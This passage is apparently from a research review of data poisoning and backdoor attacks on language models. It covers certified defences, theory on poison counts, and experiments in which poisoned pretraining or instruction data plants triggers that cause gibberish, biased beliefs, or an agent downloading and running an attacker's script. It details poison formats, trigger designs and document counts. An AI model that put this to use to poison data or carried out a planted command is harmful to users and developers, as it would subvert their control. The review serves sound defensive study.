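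| MNIST (60,000) | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 1,000 | None | 44.5% | 23.2% |

Digits are so easy to classify that when a model is trained on only 20 of them, its vote is still useful. Photographs are harder. When the training set is split into 1,000 parts, the combined vote is right on fewer than half of the test photographs, so fewer than half can be certified as correctly classified.

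Souly and colleagues found in their experiments that 250 documents were enough to poison a model. To withstand that many, the winner would need a lead of 500 votes, which takes at least 500 models even if they all agree. If the models split 60 to 40, the lead is a fifth of the total, and the developer needs 2,500 models.

Splitting the data this way need not increase the total computation for training, since each document still goes to only one model, but it lowers quality. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion weights. Divided among 500 models, that gives each one 22 billion tokens, enough at the same ratio for a model with about one billion weights. To keep all 500 at full size, the developer would need 5,500 trillion tokens of separate text and 500 full training runs, and would have to run every model to produce each word. *Certified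 Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) also says that voting methods may need thousands of models and thousands of times more data.

According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's unproved conjecture holds. A cleverer scheme might therefore not help much. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) instead adds random noise to the data, but still demonstrates its certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

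The certificate assumes that a small part of the data is enough to train a competent model, which is not true of frontier language models. It also assumes that the models share no training data. If a developer fine-tuned all 500 models from the same pretrained model, a poisoned page in the pretraining corpus could influence every vote.

Text generation poses a further problem because the vote certifies one label at a time, and an answer may contain hundreds of tokens. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) adapts the method to calculate how many poisoned items it would take to induce a particular harmful token or phrase. The adapted method certified more than 90 per cent of cases against nine poisoned items over stretches of at least 20 tokens. Nine is far fewer than 250, but this protection could matter for a small fine-tuning set if the developer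 knows every contributor.

### Poison count and poison rate in theory

Theorists have results for attacks that depend on the poison rate and for attacks that depend on the poison count. Classical statistics works with the rate, or share, as in the marrow example, where the attacker had to match the number of honest reports to take over the median. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) also limits the attacker to a fixed share of the data. Its lower bound on the harm applies when that share is below $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a type of model can label in every possible way. The bound guarantees only that each learner has some data distribution on which poisoning can do this much harm. That distribution may differ between learners, and web text may not resemble it.

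A backdoor with an invented trigger differs from the marrow reports because no honest document contains the trigger. The attacker outnumbers everyone else on that subject with a single page. This gives an informal reason to expect the count to matter, and *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) contains a theorem that points the same way. The number of poisoned examples that suffices for a backdoor is of the order of

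$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail and $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attack fails. The size of the clean dataset does not appear. For a linear classifier with 1,000 features, $d$ is 1,001, so a backdoor that fails on at most 1 per cent of triggered inputs takes about 100,000 poisoned examples, up to a constant factor.

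For a language model, $d$ grows with its billions of weights, and the formula gives an absurdly large number. This doesn't contradict the 250-document result, because the formula gives a sufficient amount, not the minimum. But it doesn't explain why Souly and colleagues found that about the same number of documents was enough for models of 600 million and 13 billion weights. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves that a backdoor is possible only if the model has spare capacity to memorise labels for inputs that are irrelevant to its real task. Large language models memorise a lot of text, so they probably meet this condition, although the theorem assumes a classifier with one correct label per input.

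In other results, the poison rate is one factor among several. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) also includes the trigger's direction and strength and the distribution of the clean data. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) plots a "budget curve" of the weakest trigger that reaches a chosen attack success rate at each poison rate. It assumes that the data form two bell-shaped clusters and that the trigger shifts inputs in a fixed direction. There is no agreed way to measure how strongly an odd phrase, used as a trigger, shifts a sentence.

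Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study damage to a model's general quality, measured by how much worse it predicts clean text as the poison rate $\varepsilon$ rises. If the loss varies smoothly and clean training has reached a true optimum, the damage grows as $\varepsilon^2$, because poison shifts the weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and a small shift from the optimum raises the loss in proportion to the square of the shift. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. The square of that rate is about $2.6\times10^{-12}$, so a developer could hardly expect general quality scores to reveal such an attack.

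However, in pretraining runs by Halder and colleagues, damage grew as a fractional power of the poison rate instead of its square, so at least one assumption fails. The researchers suggest that rare examples carry much of what a model learns, and that training stops before the model has absorbed them all. In a simplified model with this property, the exponent depends on the amount of data per dimension. With a typical tail parameter of 4, doubling the poison rate multiplies the damage by 1.6 when data are limited and by 2.8 when they are ample, compared with 4 under the square law. The researchers present the link to language models as a hypothesis, and they did not measure backdoors.

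*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) offers a small regression model of fine-tuning in which poisoning requires a minimum number of poisoned examples. Below that number, no amount of clean data makes the behaviour appear, but above it, related clean data can strengthen the behaviour, presumably because examples without the trigger help the model learn what the trigger changes. The regression model also predicts that poisoned examples alone will never be enough, yet 50,000 of them did pass on the trait without any clean data. The regression model leaves out batching, although the smallest effective count in the experiments was about one poisoned example per batch. *SilentCall* (2026), an experiment on fine-tuned agents, also found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether a backdoor took hold. None of these theories predicts the number 250.

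### Why a detector needs assumptions

Many detectors look for outliers, on the assumption that poisoned items differ from honest ones. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that this cannot work in general. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains cat ears", and a trigger also fits that definition. Suppose several hundred gardening pages follow an odd phrase with advice in rhyme. The cause may be an attacker or an old local custom. Because the pages could be identical in both cases, a detector that uses only the dataset cannot distinguish them.

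They support the argument with pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted hats onto some training images of cats, which remained plausible pictures, and kept the correct label, "cat". Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model towards "cat". They also found a backdoor that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball".

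Every detector therefore depends on an assumption, and an attacker who knows it can try to violate it. Some detectors rely on poisoned and clean items separating inside the network, and others on the trigger being small or on poison lowering accuracy on clean data. Partition voting relies on the features a model needs appearing in more examples than the attacker can supply. Khaddaj and colleagues instead propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one for which an extra example changes the model's output most. They reason that a stronger natural feature would make a better backdoor than the attacker's own. To illustrate the measure on CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned dataset, which is infeasible for a large language model.

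In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion by treating detection as a statistical test. They prove that no detector can work against every attacker without some knowledge of the attack, except where each data item can take very few values. The exception doesn't cover web pages, which can contain almost any sequence of words. The researchers add that detection can still succeed in specific settings.

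Both arguments assume that the defender knows nothing beyond the data, which is doubtful for web text. Developers know that ordinary pages rarely turn into gibberish after a fixed phrase, and that is enough to catch some crude attacks. They may also have provenance records showing that one account posted all the rhyming pages in one week, which could distinguish the attack from the custom even if the text is identical.

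### Undetectable backdoors and who can plant them

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove a stronger result about a different attacker, one who trains the model. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company wants to be able to change any decision by slightly altering the application, without the bank finding out.

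One method uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature check to the model, which treats some minor digits of each application as a possible signature and triggers the payload if the signature is valid. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree. Someone without the key who has seen many triggered applications still cannot make a new one. However, an inspector who reads the model's code might notice the signature check.

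Another method hides the tampering even if the bank can inspect the weights, the architecture and the training data, but it works only for particular kinds of network. In one of these, the first layer compares each input with many random directions, and training adjusts only the weights that combine the results. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and changes only the random directions, giving them a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to any input then reverses the network's answer. Telling these directions from truly random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that modern cryptography relies on.

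Both methods require control of the finished model or of the random numbers used in training. An outsider who publishes web pages controls neither, so a laboratory that trains its own models faces this attack only from an insider or through a model it obtained elsewhere. The theorem on random directions also assumes that the first layer keeps its random initial weights, whereas training a language model changes all its layers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends undetectable backdoors to language models, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends them to direct edits of a model's weights, but these attackers also produce or alter the model itself.

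Goldwasser and colleagues thought that data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in their sense, because known statistical methods pick up its traces. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit, which is that poisoning cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn from examples. Suppose training on a set of examples, some with the trigger and some without, produces a model that gives the payload on new triggered inputs and not on others. Anyone can then test an input for the trigger by giving it to the model and watching for the payload, so the training run has learned the attacker's rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the run and learn the rule too.

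In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko compared two rules based on a secret. With an easy secret, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together, and with a hard one both stayed at chance. The proof does not cover poison that an attacker has optimised around a secret, and repeating a pretraining run would be very expensive. The proof also assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, but a developer screening a web crawl has none. Kaneko notes that in practice such examples come from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or from investigations after an attack.

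## Experiments that poison pretraining data

No theory predicts how much poisoned data it takes to change a language model's behaviour, so researchers measure it by poisoning a corpus and training models on it from scratch. Because pretraining takes a lot of computing time, these models are small and their training is short by commercial standards. Most of the researchers also wanted to know whether a poisoned behaviour survives post-training, since few people use a model that has only been pretrained.

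### Which behaviours survive post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens from the corpus used to train OLMo, a family of fully open models. Poison made up 0.1 per cent of those tokens and was scattered at random. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of helpful and safe answers and applied DPO. They assumed an attacker who could add text to the corpus but did not know the model's design and could not influence post-training.

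The attacks target chatbots, so the poisoned documents imitated chats. Developers mark who is speaking in a chat with a fixed format called a chat template, and an outsider would not know which template a future model will use. The researchers therefore wrote their poison in five existing models' templates, all different from the one they used in post-training. They tested four attacks, each on separate models.

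| Attack | Trigger | Intended behaviour | Result after fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Yes | Produces gibberish | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Context extraction | Yes | Repeats its input, including private instructions | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Jailbreak | Yes | Complies with harmful requests | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
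| Belief manipulation | No | Favours a chosen product or a false fact | Consistent shift towards the attacker's answer |

The researchers counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity under another model exceeded 100. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and a value above 100 means roughly that the model gave the average token less than a 1 in 100 chance. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones by this measure.

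Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training, so the term covers both weak and strong effects. The gibberish backdoor worked almost every time in some models. For belief manipulation, the researchers used 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, and measured the probabilities a model gave to two prewritten answers, one for each side. A model can favour the attacker's answer on this test without writing it in a response. Some models did write it, including one with 7 billion parameters that produced a response saying Texas was slightly smaller than California, with invented areas for both.

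The failure of the jailbreak is harder to interpret than the successes. The trigger still changed what the models wrote, but they often produced incoherent text rather than a harmful answer. The researchers suggest that their briefly trained models may not have been capable enough to learn such a complex pattern. If so, the safety training may have done less to prevent the jailbreak than it appears, and a more capable model might learn it from the same poisoned data.

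The researchers then lowered the poison rate for the gibberish attack in tenfold steps. At 0.01 per cent the attack was about as strong as at 0.1 per cent, and it still clearly survived post-training at 0.001 per cent, or one million poisoned tokens. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so the poison rate and the number of poisoned tokens fell together, and the experiment doesn't show whether adding clean text would dilute the attack.

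### Separating poison count from poison rate

Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean text, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a smaller share of their training data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount a widely used estimate recommends for a given computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They tested each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

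A poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, the trigger, and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers tested each model by giving it 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of the text it generated next. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. For the smallest model trained on its recommended amount of text, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the tokens, about 20 times the share for the largest. The backdoor also appeared after models of different sizes had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, most consistently in the runs with 500.

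Further experiments used a different payload, in which the model switches from English to German. To avoid the cost of full pretraining, the researchers resumed training from published intermediate versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. A model processes training texts in groups called batches and updates its weights after each batch. The researchers varied how often batches contained poisoned examples and how much of those batches the examples filled. Poison rates ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates.

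The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when they made up more of each batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so 20 poisoned examples in one batch would teach it less than 20 spread over several batches. An outsider's documents would usually end up scattered through the corpus, which is the more effective arrangement.

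They also inserted batches made up entirely of poison into versions of Pythia from early, middle and late in its training, keeping the size of the updates constant. All three versions learned the backdoor after about four batches of 1,024 texts, or roughly 4,000 poisoned examples, although the latest had already trained on four times as much clean text as the earliest. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one backdoor and one way of inserting it. The more general finding is that adding clean data hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required.

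Clean training after the poisoning slowly weakened the German backdoor. In the latest version of Pythia, the attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps, so each further drop took longer. Backdoors that all started with success rates near 100 per cent faded at different speeds depending on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but the researchers had only three such cases and drew no rule from them.

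Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German. This soon stopped during clean training, while the response to the real trigger faded more slowly. Poisoning early in pretraining may therefore leave a backdoor that is weaker but that testers are less likely to find by accident.

The 72 models had no post-training. In a smaller test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia on German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. They chose this data to train directly against the payload, much as safety training works against harmful answers. Ordinary post-training doesn't specifically train against producing gibberish after an odd phrase, which may be why the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues survived it.

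### Backdoors that make an agent run a command

A backdoored agent with access to a computer can do more damage than a model that outputs gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so a single memorised command can serve many purposes after the model's release.

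The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3, on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. They then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, first with fine-tuning, then with DPO, and finally with reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check.

They compared two kinds of poisoned document. A demonstration is an imitation chat in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. A declaration states the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a technical manual or a note about a software change. For the rhyming backdoor described earlier, a demonstration would be a chat in which someone uses the odd phrase and gets gardening advice in rhyme, and a declaration would be a page saying that gardening advice given after the phrase always rhymes.

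They also compared two triggers. The rare trigger was a run of unusual punctuation that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The ordinary trigger was any file path (the address of a file on a computer) that contained a particular AI company's name. Such a path could appear in a user's own request on that company's machines without the attacker doing anything. But this payload would fail on a network with no outside connections, because the agent could not download the script.

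For each of about 1,000 test prompts per trigger, the researchers let the agent try 32 times. Their main measure, Pass@32, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 attempts contained the payload. Pass@1 is the share of all individual attempts that contained it. If the agent produces the payload with probability $p$ on each attempt at a prompt, the chance that the prompt counts as a success is

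$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

A prompt with a 2 per cent chance of producing the payload on each attempt therefore has a 48 per cent chance of counting as a success. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a released agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Pass@1 is better for estimating what happens on a single occasion. The following results are for declarations at a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, after all three later stages, averaged over three seeds.

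| Trigger | Weights | Pass@32 (range across seeds) | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5 to 30.6) | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4 to 83.5) | 10.9% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9 to 96.7) | 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0 to 3.6) | 0.1% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3 to 9.4) | 0.4% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8 to 20.0) | 1.8% |

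When a request contained the ordinary trigger, the largest agent produced the command in about half of its attempts. Clean models never produced it, and poisoned models did so in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts at similar prompts without the rare trigger. The ordinary trigger worked equally well with file paths that had not appeared in the poisoned data, so the model had learned the general pattern. Scores on standard tests did not reveal the backdoor.

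Post-training made this backdoor more apparent. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's average Pass@32 rose from 30.2 per cent after pretraining to 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning, then barely changed during DPO and reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues attribute the low initial score to the chat format used in their tests, which a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned. A developer who tests for such a backdoor before fine-tuning could therefore miss it.

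Demonstrations worked much less well than declarations. In the model with 4 billion weights, they reached 3.2 per cent with the ordinary trigger and 0.0 per cent with the rare one. The researchers suggest that a demonstration teaches a habit of replying, which clean chats later overwrite, while a declaration teaches a belief, which clean training in tool use leaves uncorrected. They did not test this explanation directly. The declarations were also written in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20, so variety may account for part of the difference.

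The comparison between triggers has a similar weakness, because the two triggers appeared in different kinds of task. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set something up on a computer, where running a downloaded script is a fairly natural step. The rare trigger appeared in unrelated tasks, such as finding recently changed files, and the researchers had removed requests to download or install anything. Some of the gap between 92.7 and 10.5 per cent may therefore come from the difference in tasks rather than the triggers.

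### Why 250 documents were not enough for the agent

The abstract of *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports an attack success rate of roughly 92 per cent for the largest model and a rate that stays positive when only 0.0005 per cent of the data is poisoned, but these results come from different triggers. The 92 per cent rate was measured with the ordinary trigger at a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, or about 500,000 documents. The result at 0.0005 per cent comes from a single training run with the rare trigger and 2,500 documents, where Pass@32 was 1.4 per cent (14 of 1,000 prompts) and Pass@1 was 0.07 per cent (about 22 of 32,000 attempts).

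Hu and colleagues trained several other models on data with few poisoned documents, all of which were declarations. They trained each model with one seed, and in most runs they used a corpus suited to the model's size.

| Poisoned documents | Weights and corpus | Trigger | Pass@32 after all stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Five runs, 0.6 to 4 billion weights | Both | 0.0% in every run |
| 2,500 | 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | Rare | 0.1% |
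| 2,500 | 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | Ordinary | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | Ordinary | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | Rare | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | Rare | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | Rare | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | Rare | 0.8% |

The agent backdoor failed every time with 250 poisoned documents, although that number was enough to make models of up to 13 billion weights produce gibberish. One reason is probably that the agent has to reproduce one command with the right web address, whereas almost any nonsense counts as gibberish. The agent's test was also stricter. Souly and colleagues appended the trigger to ordinary text, just as in their poisoned documents, and measured the result at the end of pretraining. The agent's test came after three more stages of training and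 placed the trigger in chats whose template never appeared in the poisoned documents.

The documents also differed in length. Those of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The declarations were about 200 tokens long, so 2,500 of them came to roughly 500,000. Because the two groups used similar amounts of poisoned text, document length doesn't explain why Souly and colleagues got a reliable gibberish backdoor while the declarations produced a command in fewer than one attempt in a thousand.

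The two results are compatible, because a backdoor may need far more than 250 poisoned documents and still need the same number in a larger corpus. The three runs with 50,000 documents offer a way to check this for agent actions, but they gave 0.6, 20.8 and 0.8 per cent in order of size. The 20.8 per cent is also higher than the 4.0 per cent average for the same model size and trigger at four times the poison rate on a larger corpus. With so much variation between runs, it is not yet clear whether agent backdoors depend on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the corpus. Finding out would require several seeds for each combination of poison count and corpus size, as in the gibberish experiments.

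It is also unclear how the ordinary trigger behaves at low rates in the largest agent. It nearly always worked there with about 500,000 documents and never worked with 250. The researchers tested no amounts in between, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range.

### Does a larger model make the poison last longer?

In experiments by Hu and colleagues, larger agents were easier to backdoor. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the reverse after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, their paper, is mainly about how much text posted in public comments reaches a training corpus, but they also trained models to see what effect such text would have.

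The poison favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and had no trigger. For each of three pairs of companies, the researchers wrote 60 short questions with biased answers, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on about 40 tokens per weight, then fine-tuned them on clean chats and safety examples. A model's score is how often it gives a higher probability to an answer that favours the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models scored a little above 50 per cent. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added when it was written to look like a chat.

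| Weights | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.001% poison, after fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, 0.1 per cent poison had about the same effect at every model size. After fine-tuning, around 40 per cent of that effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15 per cent in the two largest. Poison that imitated an ordinary question and answer, without labels for the speakers, had no clear effect on the two largest models after fine-tuning. Each score rests on 20 test items per pair of companies, so the remaining differences are too small to rank with confidence. After fine-tuning,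 the two largest models had slightly higher scores with 0.01 per cent poison than with 0.1 per cent.

At a poisoning rate of 0.001 per cent, the effect before fine-tuning grew with model size, from 3.0 to 11.2 points, possibly because Graf and colleagues trained larger models on more text. At the same rate, the largest model was therefore trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest, or roughly 520,000 poisoned tokens. At 0.01 per cent, the smallest model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points, less than the largest model at 0.001 per cent, although poison was ten times more common in its corpus. This is weak evidence that the number of poisoned tokens matters more than the rate, because model size also differed.

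Hu and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens. This came to about 167 tokens per weight for the smallest model and 25 for the largest, while the recommended amount is around 20. Because the largest models had more weights but much less training per weight, the experiment cannot show which of the two differences made the backdoor stronger. The backdoor's average strength rises with model size for both triggers, but the ranges across seeds overlap for the rare trigger.

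The two groups also measured different things. A preference for Boeing is a slight shift on a topic that plenty of unpoisoned text discusses, and Graf and colleagues could measure it before the model had learned to chat. Fine-tuning could then only keep it or weaken it. The agent's command depends on following instructions and using a command line, which the model learns to do in fine-tuning. A larger agent learns those skills better, and this alone could raise its score even if it remembered the rule no better than a small agent. Hu and colleagues instead suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training.

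Zhang and colleagues found that belief manipulation, the attack on which the Boeing test was based, still had an effect after fine-tuning and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their results therefore don't support a simple rule that larger models keep triggered backdoors and lose general biases. Of the attacks they tested, only context extraction varied clearly with model size, working better in larger models. Souly and colleagues found that size had almost no effect on the gibberish backdoor. To test the rule directly, researchers could train models of several sizes on a corpus containing both kinds of poison and give them all the same post-training.

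The poison in the Boeing experiment was also unusually repetitive. Its forty short texts together contain perhaps 2,000 tokens, so each would have to appear around 26,000 times to fill 0.1 per cent of the largest model's corpus. Software that removes repeated passages could delete much of this text. Hu and colleagues instead had a language model write their documents on 10,000 topics. These documents look more like ordinary web text, and their variety may also help a model apply the rule in new situations.

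### Triggers that never appear in the corpus

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can learn to connect a trigger with a response even when neither sequence appears in the training data. A developer who searches the corpus for the trigger can therefore miss the backdoor. The paper presents the method as a way for dataset owners to find out whether someone has trained a model on their data, but an attacker could use the same mechanism.

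The method relies on gradients. In training, each text produces a gradient, a list that gives, for every weight, the direction and size of the change that would make the text more probable. The researchers chose a secret prompt and a secret response made of random tokens, then calculated the gradient that this pair would produce. They searched for other token sequences with a similar gradient. If $g_s$ is the gradient of the secret pair and $g_p(x)$ that of a candidate text $x$, the search maximises

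$$\cos\big(g_s,\,g_p(x)\big),$$

which is close to 1 when both gradients point the same way. Training on the resulting texts pushes the weights in nearly the direction that training on the secret pair would have done.

Tokens are separate items, so the search cannot move from one to another in small steps. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore optimise a blend of tokens at each position and pick actual tokens at the end. The search also needs a trained model to calculate gradients on, so the method assumes the attacker knows the target's architecture and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. That is more than the other experiments assume, although developers of open models publish both.

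The researchers tested the method on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights. They crafted the poison with one model and then trained another, from a different random start, on 5 to 10 billion tokens. For the model with 360 million weights, poison made up 0.003 per cent of the corpus. Scores on standard tests did not differ significantly between poisoned and clean models.

The headline result is a p-value below $10^{-55}$ for the largest model, which is the probability that a model never trained on the poison would match the secret responses at least as well. This is very strong evidence that the model trained on the poison, but weaker evidence of how strong the behaviour is. A response token counts as a hit if it is among the model's 20 most probable next tokens, even if the model would rarely write it. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a hit has about a 1 in 2,500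 chance of happening at random. Four hits out of four have a probability of around $3\times10^{-14}$, close to the best result that Bouaziz and colleagues report for the medium-sized model with four one-token secrets.

An attacker who wanted an agent to run a command would need the model to write dozens of tokens correctly, which is much harder. Including the secret pair directly in the corpus also worked better than the indirect method. A search for a known trigger would not find the indirect poison, but a fluency filter might well remove it, because the method selects tokens for their gradients and not for their meaning.

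### The distance to frontier models

Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers put harmless backdoors into large training runs so that researchers could follow them through the whole pipeline. Godey and colleagues did something similar in *Gaperon* (2025), a family of open French and English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They included harmless poison in the 2 to 4 trillion training tokens as a testbed for safety research. Other researchers can use such models to study backdoors without paying for their own pretraining run.

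The largest model in the other experiments had 13 billion weights and read 260 billion tokens. Vassilev and colleagues cite 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion weights, which is about 40 times as much text. In a corpus of that size, 250 gibberish documents would make up about 0.000004 per cent of the tokens, roughly one fortieth of the lowest rate at which Souly and colleagues' attack succeeded. Their results give some reason to expect that the backdoor would still work, because a 20-fold drop in the rate made little difference, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

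Predictions for the agent backdoor are even less certain. If success depends on the poison rate, an attacker would need about 55 million short documents to poison 0.1 per cent of an 11-trillion-token corpus. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents, 500,000 might be enough, and a larger model might need fewer still. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they base this on three model sizes that differ by a factor of less than seven, and the trend may not hold for models a hundred times larger.

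Commercial training also differs from these experiments because it often includes midtraining. Hu and colleagues point out that midtraining's effect on poison is unknown. It might remove a backdoor, or strengthen it if some of the poison got into the selected data. Commercial reinforcement learning probably also involves far more than 200 tasks, and an agent that encounters its trigger during this training could lose reward for running an irrelevant command.

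These researchers all added their poison to a corpus that was ready for training. A real attacker's documents would first have to pass through text extraction, deduplication and quality filters, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the finished corpus would have to publish more.

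## Experiments on later training stages and on data that looks harmless

An outsider has a harder time getting an example into post-training data than publishing a web page, but each example that gets in has more influence. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) notes that instruction datasets are small compared with the pretraining corpus. Alpaca, a popular set of instructions and answers, has 52,000 examples, few enough for a team to read. Developers also tend to keep this data private, and Hu and colleagues poisoned only pretraining data partly because they regard post-training data as usually private and safe. But developers often train on a small dataset several times, and less training follows that could weaken what the model learned from it.

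Private training data may still come from strangers. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) lists three ways to build an instruction dataset: combining existing datasets, generating examples with another model, and having people write or select them. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) note that Google's FLAN-PaLM drew on more than a thousand open datasets and that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on its users' prompts. An attacker could therefore try to poison the data by working for a contractor, adding to an open dataset, submitting prompts as a user, or publishing a model's output.

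### Instruction data

Wan and colleagues fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion weights on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. Half of the datasets were for judging whether a text was favourable, and half for judging whether it was toxic. They put between 20 and 400 poisoned examples into five of the ten datasets to make the model judge any text favourably if it mentioned a certain film character. In the cruder version of the attack, they took hostile sentences containing the character's name and labelled them "positive".

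They then tested the models on thirteen tasks that were not part of training, using only negative texts that mentioned the name. With enough poison, the models with 3 and 11 billion weights misjudged nearly all of these texts, so the attack worked even on tasks the attacker had not poisoned. Accuracy on ordinary texts did not change.

A person checking the data would notice the wrong labels, so the researchers also made poison with correct ones. From a pool of truly positive sentences containing the name, they chose those with the highest score

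$$\phi(x)=\text{Norm}(\text{count}(x))-\text{Norm}(p(\text{positive}\mid x)),$$

where the first term is how often the name appears, the second is how probable a model thinks the positive label is, and Norm rescales each to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the name is Lower Tansy. "The Lower Tansy marrow was watery and rather dull, but I would buy it again" is a good candidate, because a model may take it for a complaint. When training insists that the label is "positive", the name is one of the few things left to explain it. The same property helps a defender, since poison chosen to surprise a model has a high loss. Removing high-loss examples took out many of the poisoned ones at a moderate cost in clean data.
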